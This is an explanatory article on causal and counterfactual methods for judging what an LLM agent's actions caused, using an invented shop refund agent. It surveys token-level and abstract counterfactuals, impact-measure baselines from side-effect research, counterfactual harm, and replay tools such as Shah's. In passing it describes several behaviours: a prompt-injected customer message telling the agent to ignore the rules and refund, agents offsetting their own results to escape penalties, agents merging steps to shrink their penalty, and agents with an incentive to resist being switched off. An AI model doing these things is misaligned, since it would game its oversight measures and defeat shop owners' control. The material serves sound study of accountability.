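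In an invented example, the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% in the woods, and 20%, 40% and 40% in the jungle. The agent chose 2 in the woods. We apply the Gumbel rule first to the tokens and then to M.

| Option in the jungle | Meaning | Fresh draw | Keeping the token noise | Keeping the noise behind M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cautious | 20% | 4% | 25% |
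| 2 | Faces the lion | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | Cautious | 40% | 16% | 50% |

The last column is calculated in the same way as for "decline". The probability of caution is 80% in the woods and 60% in the jungle, so an agent that was cautious in the woods is cautious in the jungle with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Options 1 and 3 split this 75% in the ratio 20 to 40, which gives them 25% and 50%. The agent faces the lion 80% of the time under one method and 25% under the other, although both methods start from the same choice.

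The abstract method needs only samples of the model's output, so an investigator can use it without access to logits. But taking enough samples takes a lot of compute, which Pona and colleagues call the method's most important limitation.

Pona and colleagues first tried the abstract method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of adventure games with labels for behaviour such as deception and physical harm. They present individual scenes but no overall score. In one scene, the agent had chosen option 0, which led to physical harm. In a different scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the options that also led to physical harm, while the token method raised the probability of option 0 regardless of what that option meant there. The second scene also had an extra option, for which the first scene provided no noise value, so they had to use zero.

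They give figures for their other two tests. In the first, they altered GPT2-XL's internal representations so that it wrote biographies more like those of women, and asked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In the second, they changed the last token of a Reddit comment's opening and asked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. They repeated each test with categories drawn up by another language model. The table shows how often the most likely category in the counterfactual differed from the observed one.

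| Test | Categories | Abstract method | Token method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Drawn up by a model | 12% | 38% |
| Reddit, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit, GPT2-XL | Drawn up by a model | 27% | 54% |
| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 5% | 37% |
| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Drawn up by a model | 41% | 67% |

In one biography, a journalist became an attorney when they kept the token noise and stayed a journalist under the abstract method.

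These results show that the method does what its designers intended. They are weaker evidence that its counterfactuals are correct, because the method uses the observed category to choose the new text and the score then measures whether that category survived. The alteration may itself change which professions the model writes about, and holding the profession steady would hide this from an engineer looking for side effects. Pona and colleagues checked that their method had not simply undone the alteration, and found similar proportions of male and female pronouns with both methods.

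### Who chooses the categories

An expert can choose the categories, as with the professions and emotions, and train a classifier to apply them. The classifier may make mistakes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the profession classifier scored 0.85 and the emotion classifier scored 0.63. Alternatively, a language model can read sample texts from both the actual and the counterfactual situation, propose a list of topics, and assign each text to one. This saves the expert's time, but each case gets its own list, so the topics for two incidents may not be comparable.

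Pona and colleagues warn that too few categories hide important differences between actions, while too many make the results needlessly complex and hard to interpret. For the shop, "Replied to the customer" would be too coarse because it covers both refunds and refusals. A separate category for every wording would be too fine and would bring back the problems with tokens. The paper gives no formula for finding the right level; the choice depends on the expert's judgement or on how the language model sorts the texts.

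Two reasonable categories can also give opposite answers. Suppose the shop asks what its agent would have done about the coffee machine if the delivery record had loaded. If the shop describes the observed action as "did what the customer asked", the agent would probably have given the refund anyway. If the shop describes it as "gave the customer the benefit of the doubt", the agent would probably have refused, because the record would have removed the doubt. The refund message fits both descriptions, so the shop should write down its categories beforehand, as the insurance contract did with its safe default.

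If the shop recorded the token noise and knows its sampler, it can calculate what its own software would have printed after a given change, with the advantage that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's choice of category. The abstract method is instead used to estimate what an agent that had behaved in a certain way would have done elsewhere, which is probably more useful for judging whether the agent is too generous.

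### Many ways to refuse

Coarse categories cause a further problem when they describe the alternative. "Refused" covers several kinds of message, and these can have different effects. Write v for a way of refusing and Y for the outcome. Then

average Y(refused) = Σ P(v | refused) × average Y(v)

where the sum runs over all the ways of refusing. The effect of refusing is therefore an average of the effects of the different ways, weighted by how often the agent uses each of them. If the mix changes, so does the average.

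As before, refusing a false $400 claim costs the shop nothing if the agent gives reasons, and an average of $100 if it doesn't, because the clerks then pay one such claim in four. Suppose in June the agent gives reasons in 80% of its refusals. Refusing a false claim then costs an average of $20, so refunding it instead costs the shop an extra $380. In July the developer updates the model to write shorter messages, and the agent gives reasons in only 20% of its refusals. Refusing now costs an average of $80, so the effect of refunding falls to $320.

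In the second month, each refund and each kind of refusal costs as much as before, but the agent uses the worse kind of refusal more often. An analyst who compared the two months might wrongly conclude that the agent's refunds had become less harmful. For the same reason, a figure from one shop may not hold in another whose agent refuses differently. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that results can carry over to new settings in ways that are hard to predict.

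The weights should also suit the case under assessment. In the refund equations, the agent refuses only when it has seen the delivery record, so every refusal in its logs could cite evidence. In the coffee machine case, it had no record to cite, so if it had refused, it might well have given no reasons. The effect of the refund would then be $300 instead of $400. An analyst who took the weights from the logs would miss this difference.

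*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives a medical example in which two treatments that produce the same total cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease. High LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and high HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know of neither and measure only the total. The total is medium when one of the two is high and the other low. A treatment that produces a medium total with high HDL leaves patients with a 10% chance of heart disease, and one that produces it with high LDL leaves them with an 80% chance. On the paper's figures, about 48% of the whole population has heart disease, so the first treatment helps and the second harms. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate works out at 61%, a weighted average that neither treatment would produce.

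Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. A researcher could report both figures, weight them by how likely each version seems, or say that the information is insufficient. Reporting only one figure would be misleading, but they point out that a randomised trial would do exactly that, because its results would not show how much depended on the way the total was changed. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested "refusing" by sending every customer one standard letter, since it would learn only the effect of that letter.

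The consistency condition assumes that this problem does not arise. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, work out what researchers can still estimate when a treatment has several versions. Researchers can compare a version of one treatment with a version of another, such as a $400 refund with a refusal that gives reasons. VanderWeele and Hernán also consider effects under a mix of versions that the researcher specifies in advance. If the shop specified a mix in which half the refusals give reasons and half do not, the effect of refunding a false claim would be $350 in both June and July. This makes the months comparable, but the specified mix differs from the mix of refusals the agent actually made.

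Often only one side of a comparison is vague. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* deals with liver transplants, where donor livers differ in quality but going without a transplant counts as a single version. With a language model, both sides are usually vague, since it can word either a refund approval or a refusal in many ways.

### When the differences do no harm

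Nobody can specify an action completely, but a partial specification is often enough. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that medium total cholesterol gives a 30% chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is as vague as before, but its effect on heart disease is now definite. VanderWeele and Hernán likewise describe settings in which researchers can ignore the versions of a treatment and still reach correct conclusions.

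The same vagueness can be harmless for one outcome and harmful for another. In both cholesterol examples, high HDL also raises the chance of a different disease from 20% to 90%, so the two treatments still differ in their effect on that disease. In the shop, no money is paid out on the evening of a refusal, whether or not the refusal gives reasons. After thirty days, the amount paid on a false claim differs by an average of $100 between the two kinds of refusal. An analyst therefore has to separate them when measuring the month's payments, but not when measuring only the evening's.

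Epidemiologists disagree about whether the effect of a vaguely specified action can be estimated. Some argue that it is difficult or impossible to estimate the effect of obesity, because no well-defined intervention changes it. Their critics reply in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al* that the theories of Judea Pearl and James Woodward avoid this difficulty in principle, because they allow any logically possible change to a variable. But in the first cholesterol example, setting total cholesterol directly still gives no single risk of heart disease until someone also chooses the HDL and LDL levels. "Refused" is underspecified in the same way, because an agent can only refuse by producing some particular text.

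With software, the shop can test whether the differences matter. It can send refusals with and without reasons to randomly chosen customers whose claims are false, wait thirty days and compare the payments. If the payments are about equal, "refused" is precise enough for that outcome. If they differ, the shop should split the category and test again.

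## What the action is compared with

The shop's agent paid $400 on a false claim while the delivery record was failing to load. At least three things could have happened instead. The agent could have refused the claim and given reasons, in which case the shop would have paid nothing. A clerk could have handled the claim that afternoon. Clerks pay 25% of false claims overall, but 30% of those they receive while the record is missing. The shop could also have kept the older program that the agent replaced, which paid 80% of such claims. If the alternative would have paid the claim with probability p, the agent's refund increased the shop's expected payment by 400 − 400p dollars.

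| What would have happened instead | Chance of paying anyway | Effect of the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent refuses with reasons | 0% | $400 |
| A clerk handles the claim | 30% | $280 |
| The older program handles the claim | 80% | $80 |

The developer who sold the shop its new agent would probably quote $80, and an auditor would probably quote $400. Both figures are correct, but they are relevant to different questions. The $80 figure helps in deciding whether to replace the old program, the $280 figure in deciding whether clerks should take over when a record is missing, and the $400 figure in judging whether the agent should have refused.

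The last two figures are averages. A clerk would have either paid this claim, in which case the refund cost nothing extra, or refused it, in which case the refund cost $400. The shop can't find out which, but it might be able to find out what the older program would have done by running the claim through a saved copy.

### The world without the system

Much of the theory behind these comparisons comes from attempts, mostly between 2015 and 2023, to train AI systems to avoid side effects. The researchers mainly had in mind reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They tested their ideas in small simulated worlds, not on agents built from language models.

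Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared the world containing an active AI with one in which nobody succeeds in turning it on. They give the AI the goal

U = u − μR

where u rewards it for its task, R penalises it for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate R, they suggest describing the world with millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R could then be the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.

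In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the signal that turns on the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The fact that the signal fails by chance matters because they use ordinary conditional probabilities to compare what the world is probably like given that the AI is on with what it is probably like given that the AI is off. If the shop switched off its agent only when its network was down, the days without the agent would also be days with few sales, and the comparison would confuse the effect of the agent with the effect of the network. A signal that fails by chance avoids most of this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein also point out the problem that people who found the AI off would probably try to turn it on again.

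The measured effect can also depend on whether the action is compared with the system being absent or with it not responding. If the shop had never installed its agent, a clerk would have taken the claim, and the effect of the refund is $280. If the agent had been running but had not replied, the customer would have phoned later, and the effect is $300. The difference would be much larger if the shop had dismissed its clerks after installing the agent.

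Most later work uses the silent system. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that an agent has a no-op, an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. They distinguish three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step.
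- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it really did until its last step, and then taken the no-op.

The starting state is easy to record, but using it as the baseline counts every later change as the agent's impact. If the shop pays its rent while the agent is answering the customer, the rent payment counts too. This baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with what other people are doing. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that avoids departures from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Neither inaction baseline creates this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

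### Putting a number on the difference

At every step, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward − β × d(c, b)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't walk through a vase to save a second.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get from c to b. Any irreversible action then earns the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more.

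Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has lost. Let reach(x, y) be the best chance of ever getting from state x to state y. (In the more general version, reach also falls as the journey gets longer.) The penalty is

d(c, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. Suppose a room holds two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are four states, because each vase is either whole or broken. With both whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 0.75.

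Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, uses a set of goals instead of a list of states. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. Naiff and Goel give the penalty for action a as

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| / Σ |Q_i(s, no-op)|

Suppose that after a no-op the agent could collect 10, 20 and 30 points on three goals, and after some action it could collect 10, 14 and 36. The action makes the second goal harder by 6 points and the third easier by 6, so the penalty is 12/60, or 0.2. Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, would give 0.1. Gains count because the designers also wanted to discourage agents from gathering power. An agent that raised its own refund limit would lose no options, but it would be penalized if the higher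 limit made one of the goals easier to achieve.

Both penalties measure what the agent can still do, which may have little to do with what people have lost. After paying a false claim, the agent can do much the same things as before, but the shop is $400 poorer. A commenter on a post by Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, makes a similar point about vases on the other side of the planet, which would not affect the agent's attainable rewards. An investigator who wants to know what people lost because of an action should therefore measure that loss directly, and take only the baseline from this work.

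### The vase, the door and the jump

Krakovna and colleagues also tested an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks. Saving it therefore departs from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase survives. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

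The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. It penalises the rescue once, at the same step as the reward, and from then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline. But in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline never penalises the agent for it.

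Researchers use inaction rollouts to detect such effects. They simulate what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it skipped that action too. A rollout would show the weekend refunds that the shop's agent scheduled on Friday, because they go out even if the agent does nothing after scheduling them.

Rollouts leave a different problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door, since closing it doesn't cancel the penalty and leaving it open adds no further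 penalty. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended inaction from the start because of cases like this. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* why neither choice is satisfactory. Agents should undo things they did only as a means to finishing the task, such as opening the door, but not the results that were the point of the task, such as saving the vase. The inaction baseline encourages agents to undo the results too, while the stepwise baseline doesn't encourage them to undo either.

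Vika's post suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent only while its task remains done, so that it loses the reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it would keep collecting rewards after finishing its task.

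A rollout can also predict harm that will never happen. Suppose a delivery robot has to jump over a ditch. After one step it is in the air. In the rollout it does nothing more, so it doesn't prepare to land, and it wrecks itself and the parcel. The penalty for jumping includes this crash, although the real robot would have carried on and landed safely. Including the crash makes sense if the concern is that the robot may lose power in mid-air, but not if the aim is to measure what the jump actually did.

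The same choice affects the refund. If the agent skips its tool call and then does nothing, the customer phones, and the effect of the tool call after thirty days is $300. If the agent skips the tool call but still sends its closing message, the effect is zero, because the shop keeps its promise. Both comparisons remove the same tool call and differ only in what the agent does next. An investigator could also let the model decide again what to do next.

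Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. If an AI system is driving on a highway, to use an example from Lindner and colleagues, inaction probably means a crash. They argue that the baseline should therefore be a safe policy, though they admit that designing one for such tasks is hard. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) think instead that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if it is bad, because the agent's actions do not cause those outcomes. This seems right for measuring an effect, since steering does prevent the crash that would follow from letting go. It is a poor comparison for training a driver, because an agent that lets go of the wheel incurs no penalty. Another suggestion, from the comments on Vika's post, is to train a simpler policy and use it in place of inaction. The shop's older program could serve the same purpose.

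### How long a step is

A stepwise comparison also depends on what counts as one step. Suppose the shop's agent corrects a price by taking the product's page offline, changing the price, and putting the page back online a few seconds later. If the page stayed offline, the shop would lose $1,000 in sales over the month. The new price doesn't affect sales.

If taking the page down and restoring it are separate steps, the first costs $1,000 compared with doing nothing, and the second gains $1,000 because the page would otherwise have stayed offline. If the agent does everything in a single script, there is only one step, and the page ends up online whether or not the agent takes it.

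| How the work is divided | Gains and losses both penalised | Only losses penalised | Gains subtracted from losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| One step | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first column of figures follows the rule of attainable utility preservation and the second follows that of relative reachability, with the shop's sales standing in for the agent's options. The computer does the same work in both rows. To see why the totals differ, write v₀ for the month's sales if the agent does nothing, v₁ for sales if it takes only the first step, and v₂ for sales if it takes both. The signed effects always add up correctly:

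(v₀ − v₁) + (v₁ − v₂) = v₀ − v₂

This stops working once the penalty uses absolute values, because |v₀ − v₁| + |v₁ − v₂| can be larger than |v₀ − v₂| but never smaller. Merging steps can therefore lower the total penalty but not raise it, as long as the outcomes are certain and every rollout ends on the same date. The same is true when the penalty counts only losses. An agent that could choose the size of its own steps would have a reason to put as much as possible into one script.

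The two-step figure is still useful if the agent might fail between the two calls, because the shop would want to know that the first call put $1,000 at risk.

A language-model agent's step could be a token, a tool call, a whole reply or a day's work, and each needs its own definition of doing nothing. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as a possible no-op, which makes sense for a whole reply. It is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a single token. The agent could end the message early, but a half-finished refund message could mean something different to the customer.

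Naiff and Goel also consider an agent that plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with inaction over the same period. Such an agent has a reason to close the door behind it if one plan covers both opening and closing the door. The comparison still leaves out effects that appear after the period ends. They think this approach may be a reasonable compromise, because undoing a recent change is usually harmless, whereas people may have come to rely on a change made long ago.

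Relative reachability would be difficult to calculate for the shop's agent because nobody can list every state of the shop, its customers and the payment service. The 2026 proposal for insuring software agents doesn't require such a list, because its contract specifies the things that count and a safe default for each action.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also let the analyst name a default action. They define the harm done to a person as

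harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(default, y*) − U(action, y))

Here y is what actually happened, y* is an outcome that the default might have produced, and U is how good each outcome is for the person. P(y*) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything known about the actual case. The formula counts only the possibilities in which the person would have been better off under the default. Expected benefit counts only those in which the person would have been worse off, and subtracting expected harm from it gives the ordinary average effect.

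The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, 30 percentage points higher than no treatment. With no treatment as the default, the first has an expected benefit of 30% and no harm. The second has a benefit of 40% and a harm of 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have survived without it. An analyst cannot distinguish the two treatments from survival rates alone, and also needs a causal model of who would have recovered anyway.

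The shop's accounts can hide harm in the same way. The agent pays 20 out of 100 false claims and clerks would pay 25, so the agent saves the shop $2,000. All 20 of the agent's mistakes occur when the record is missing. Clerks would have paid 30% of those claims, or 6, and refused the other 14, so the harm to the shop is $5,600. Clerks would also have paid 19 of the 80 false claims that the agent refused, so the benefit is $7,600. An owner who saw only the $2,000 saving might not realise that the agent made expensive mistakes clerks would have avoided.

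Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with no drug as the default. Compared with the dose that was best on average, a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the drug's effect by only 2%. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to earlier trials, so they depend on its assumptions about how individual patients would have done without the drug.

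The verdict depends heavily on the default. In one of the paper's examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If the default is that she keeps them, her behaviour matches the default and she has done him no harm. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. In both cases Alice does the same thing and Bob goes without clubs.

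Critics can object that the verdict on whether Alice harmed Bob really comes from a prior judgement about what she owed him, not from the formula. Richens and colleagues largely accept this. They say that their solution relies on a judgement about Alice's obligations, and they offer no general method for choosing a default. They argue that "Was this harmful?" is incomplete until someone says what the action is compared with, just as "Was this treatment effective?" is.

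Avoiding defaults seems worse. An analyst could calculate the harm against every possible alternative and report the largest figure, but then Alice harms everyone she could have given golf clubs to but didn't. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a different definition, which Richens and colleagues discuss. Roughly, an action is harmful if it causes someone to fall below a default level of wellbeing when another action would have left them better off. Someone still has to choose a default under this definition, but it is a level of wellbeing rather than an action.

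Normal practice is not always a good default either. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and gives the second treatment, after which the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches it and the harm is zero. They think the action should be compared with no treatment in this case, which does show harm. The shop could make a similar mistake if it reinstalled its older program and compared that program with itself. The comparison would then show no harm, even though the program pays 80% of false claims when the record is missing.

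An impact report can reduce this difficulty by separating measurement from judgement. "The refund cost $280 more than a clerk's decision would have" is a factual claim that people can check. Whether the shop should have used a clerk is a separate question about what it owed its owners and customers.

### Alternatives the agent could not have chosen

A causal model can easily include alternatives that were never open to the agent. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) gives the example of an automated process that sounds an alarm so that a human can stop it. The human stops the process only if there is an alarm and enough time to respond. In the actual case, the alarm sounded but the human didn't have enough time to respond, and the bad outcome occurred.

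In an ordinary structural causal model, an analyst can set "the human stops the process" to true even when the human did nothing because there was too little time. The bad outcome then disappears, which makes it look as though the human could have prevented it. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that an investigation should look at what made the time so short, such as the speed of the automation or a delay in the interface.

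They propose adding four things to the model:

- the variables that each agent controls
- what each agent can observe
- what each action costs in time, money or other resources
- the rules and conditions that determine whether an action is allowed

An alternative counts as feasible only if the agent could have carried it out as a sequence of actions, each allowed at that moment and possible with the resources left. If every action is allowed and uses no resources, the method gives the same answers as an ordinary causal model for the variables the agent controls. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that checking for a feasible sequence within a limited number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

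In the coffee machine case, the agent could not have cited the delivery record, so it could only have refused without giving reasons. Compared with that refusal, the effect of the refund is $300. If the agent's scaffold had no tool for contacting a clerk, the $280 comparison is ruled out too, because the agent could not have taken that option. Nor could the agent have chosen to run the older program, because only the shop could make that choice.

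Chakraborty and colleagues also allow alternatives that need several people or programs to cooperate. For example, sending the claim to a clerk might require the agent to forward it and a clerk to be free. If the shop had given the agent a way to forward the claim and a clerk was free, the alternative was feasible for the agent and the clerk together, though not for the agent alone.

An alternative that the agent could not have chosen can still be useful for measuring an effect. The $280 is what the shop would have saved on average if a clerk had taken the claim, whether or not the agent could have arranged that. But if the agent had no way to reach a clerk, it would be a mistake to treat the $280 as the cost of a bad choice by the agent. The figure is then better evidence about the shop's decision not to give the agent a way to reach one.

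## Which step of a run made the difference

The agent wrote in its notes that it would pay $400 for the coffee machine, then made the tool call that set off the payment. If the model had generated its next step again from the point where it had written those notes, it would almost certainly have produced the same call, though someone reading the log might blame the call itself.

Blocking the call would also have stopped the payment that evening, so the refund depended on both the decision and the call. But there was little chance of the agent doing something else except at the decision, so a developer who wants to know what to fix in the model has to look at that step.

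Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, starts from a similar case. A customer's message tells the agent to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that it would be a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step followed mechanically from the decision to refund.

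### Rerunning the agent from one step

Shah's open-source tool treats a run as a structural causal model, which it writes as

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Here s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action by the model, each o is the result that a tool returns, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for how the run turned out. The state at any step is the model's full input, which consists of its instructions, its list of tools and all the messages so far. Each action is a random draw, like the tokens that make it up. The user supplies the function that calculates y. For the shop, y could be 1 if the agent pays a false claim and 0 otherwise.

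An analyst can intervene on a step in five ways.

| Intervention | Example in the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Redraw the action from the same model | Let the model decide about the refund again |
| Force a particular action | Make the agent refuse |
| Replace a tool's result | Show the agent the delivery record |
| Edit the context | Delete an instruction hidden in the customer's message |
| Change the model from that step on | Let a newer model take over after the lookup |

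After any of these, the agent redoes all the later steps. The outcome varies between reruns, so Shah does many of them and reports the share that end badly, with a confidence interval.

Shah bases the search for the responsible step on redrawing, which changes only the outcome of the random draw. The analyst also doesn't have to choose an alternative such as a no-op, because the comparison is with what the same model tends to do in the same state. If the model would refuse in 40% of redraws, then 40% of the comparison cases are refusals, usually without reasons given.

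The tool has to reconstruct the exact state before it can rerun anything. A model hosted by another company may still not repeat its recorded action, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding varies slightly with the other requests the company's computers are processing. Shah therefore reports how often a replay matches the recorded actions. A model replays exactly if it runs locally, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed.

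### The last step that could still rescue the run

Suppose that when the delivery record is missing, the agent decides to refund 60% of the time. Once it has decided, it always writes the tool call and the closing message. The lookup fails again in every rerun. An analyst who redraws one step at a time, and lets the agent continue from there, gets these results:

| Step redrawn | Chance that the refund goes out | Effect of the original step |
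| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | 60% | 40 points |
| Decision | 60% | 40 points |
| Tool call | 100% | 0 |
| Closing message | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although the agent looks up the order the same way every time. This is because the whole effect comes from the decision, and the agent decides again whenever the rerun starts before the decision. Any harmless step early in a run will look important for the same reason.

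Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could still have rescued the run. In the table, that step is the decision. Another solution would be to reuse the original random draws for the later steps, as the token-level methods do, but Shah leaves this for future work because it is hard once the rerun's text has diverged from the original.

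Which step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the model garbles the tool call 2% of the time, so that the refund fails. With 100 reruns, the interval for such a small effect would usually include zero, and the rule would pick the decision. With 1,000 reruns, the interval would usually exclude zero, and the rule would pick the tool call, although the decision has about twenty times the effect. An analyst could avoid this by choosing a minimum effect size beforehand and ignoring smaller effects.

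Redrawing also can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes. In the refund equations, the agent refunds every claim when the record is missing, so redrawing its decision would always produce another refund, and the decision would appear to have no effect. If the lookup kept failing, every other step would appear to have no effect too. But replacing the failed lookup with the delivery record would stop the refund every time. A model that always obeyed hidden instructions would raise the same problem. In such cases the analyst needs one of the other four interventions, and so has to choose what to put in the step's place.

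### Two mistakes that cause a loss together

Suppose the shop adds a step in which the model checks each refund before the shop pays it. The shop now pays a false claim only if the decision and the check both go wrong, as they did in this run. When the analyst redraws them, each goes wrong independently with probability 0.3.

Redrawing the check alone lowers the chance of a wrongful payment from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the decision also means redrawing the check, which lowers the chance to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. These effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing everything can lower the chance by only 0.91. The latest-step rule picks only the check, even though the wrongful payment required both mistakes.

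Shah uses the Shapley value for cases like this. It splits a joint effect among its parts by averaging how much each part contributes when it is added, over all possible orders of adding them. Here, adding a step means keeping what the agent actually did at that step instead of redrawing it.

| Steps kept as they were | Chance of a wrongful payment |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Decision only | 0.3 |
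| Check only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

If the analyst adds the decision first, it raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21. If the analyst adds it after the check, it raises the chance from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. The decision's Shapley value is therefore

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The check has the same value by the same calculation, and the two values add up to 0.91, the whole effect.

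Shah tested the tool on an invented model of this kind, with a third step that makes no difference. The paper gives the exact total as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that q, the chance of each step going wrong again, is 0.3. The tool came close to the exact answers, estimating 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, about zero for the third, and 0.909 in total.

The number of combinations doubles with each added step, from 1,024 for ten steps to over a billion for thirty. For longer runs, the tool therefore samples some of the possible orders, pairs each with its reverse, and stops when it reaches a limit on reruns. It also makes a new estimate of the chance of failure each time a combination comes up. Reusing an earlier estimate would take less computation, but it would hide the random variation and make the results look more certain than they are.

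The Shapley value can still give credit to a step that merely carries out a decision. The agent without a check, for example, refunds 60% of the time. Keeping either its decision or its tool call guarantees the refund, so each step adds 0.4 if the analyst adds it first and nothing if second, and each gets 0.2. The tool call gets half the credit, although redrawing it alone never changed anything. This happens because the calculation keeps the original refund call even in reruns where the model has just decided to refuse.

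The evidence for Shah's tool is limited so far. Its other test used an invented three-step model in which only the middle step mattered, and the tool found that step. Both tests show that the calculations work when someone has built in the causes beforehand, but not that the tool finds the right step in a long run of a real agent. The demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared results instead of doing anything, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects from the paper's scope. With a real refund tool, testing the shop's agent this way could send a customer hundreds of refunds.

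In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) treat replay as the strongest available evidence of what a step contributed. They warn that a log's text is often not enough to restore the original situation. Replay may also need a snapshot of the environment, because some operations are irreversible, outside services change, and some of the state may never have been logged.

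### Replacing a step with a better one

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for a replacement that would have worked, instead of asking what the same model would usually do. They give a language model the step, its context and feedback about the failure, and have it propose three small corrections. They then work out how the run would have ended with each one. The score of a step is

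max over k of [1 if replacement k repairs the run, otherwise 0]

so a step counts as responsible if any of the replacements turns failure into success.

This score depends on how many corrections are proposed for each step. If each proposal had a 20% chance of repairing the run, a step would count as responsible 49% of the time with three proposals and 89% of the time with ten. A stronger model would also find more repairs, and so more responsible steps, in the same log. The score is useful to someone who wants to repair the run, but it is weak evidence of how likely the agent was to act differently, because the agent itself might never have made any of these corrections.

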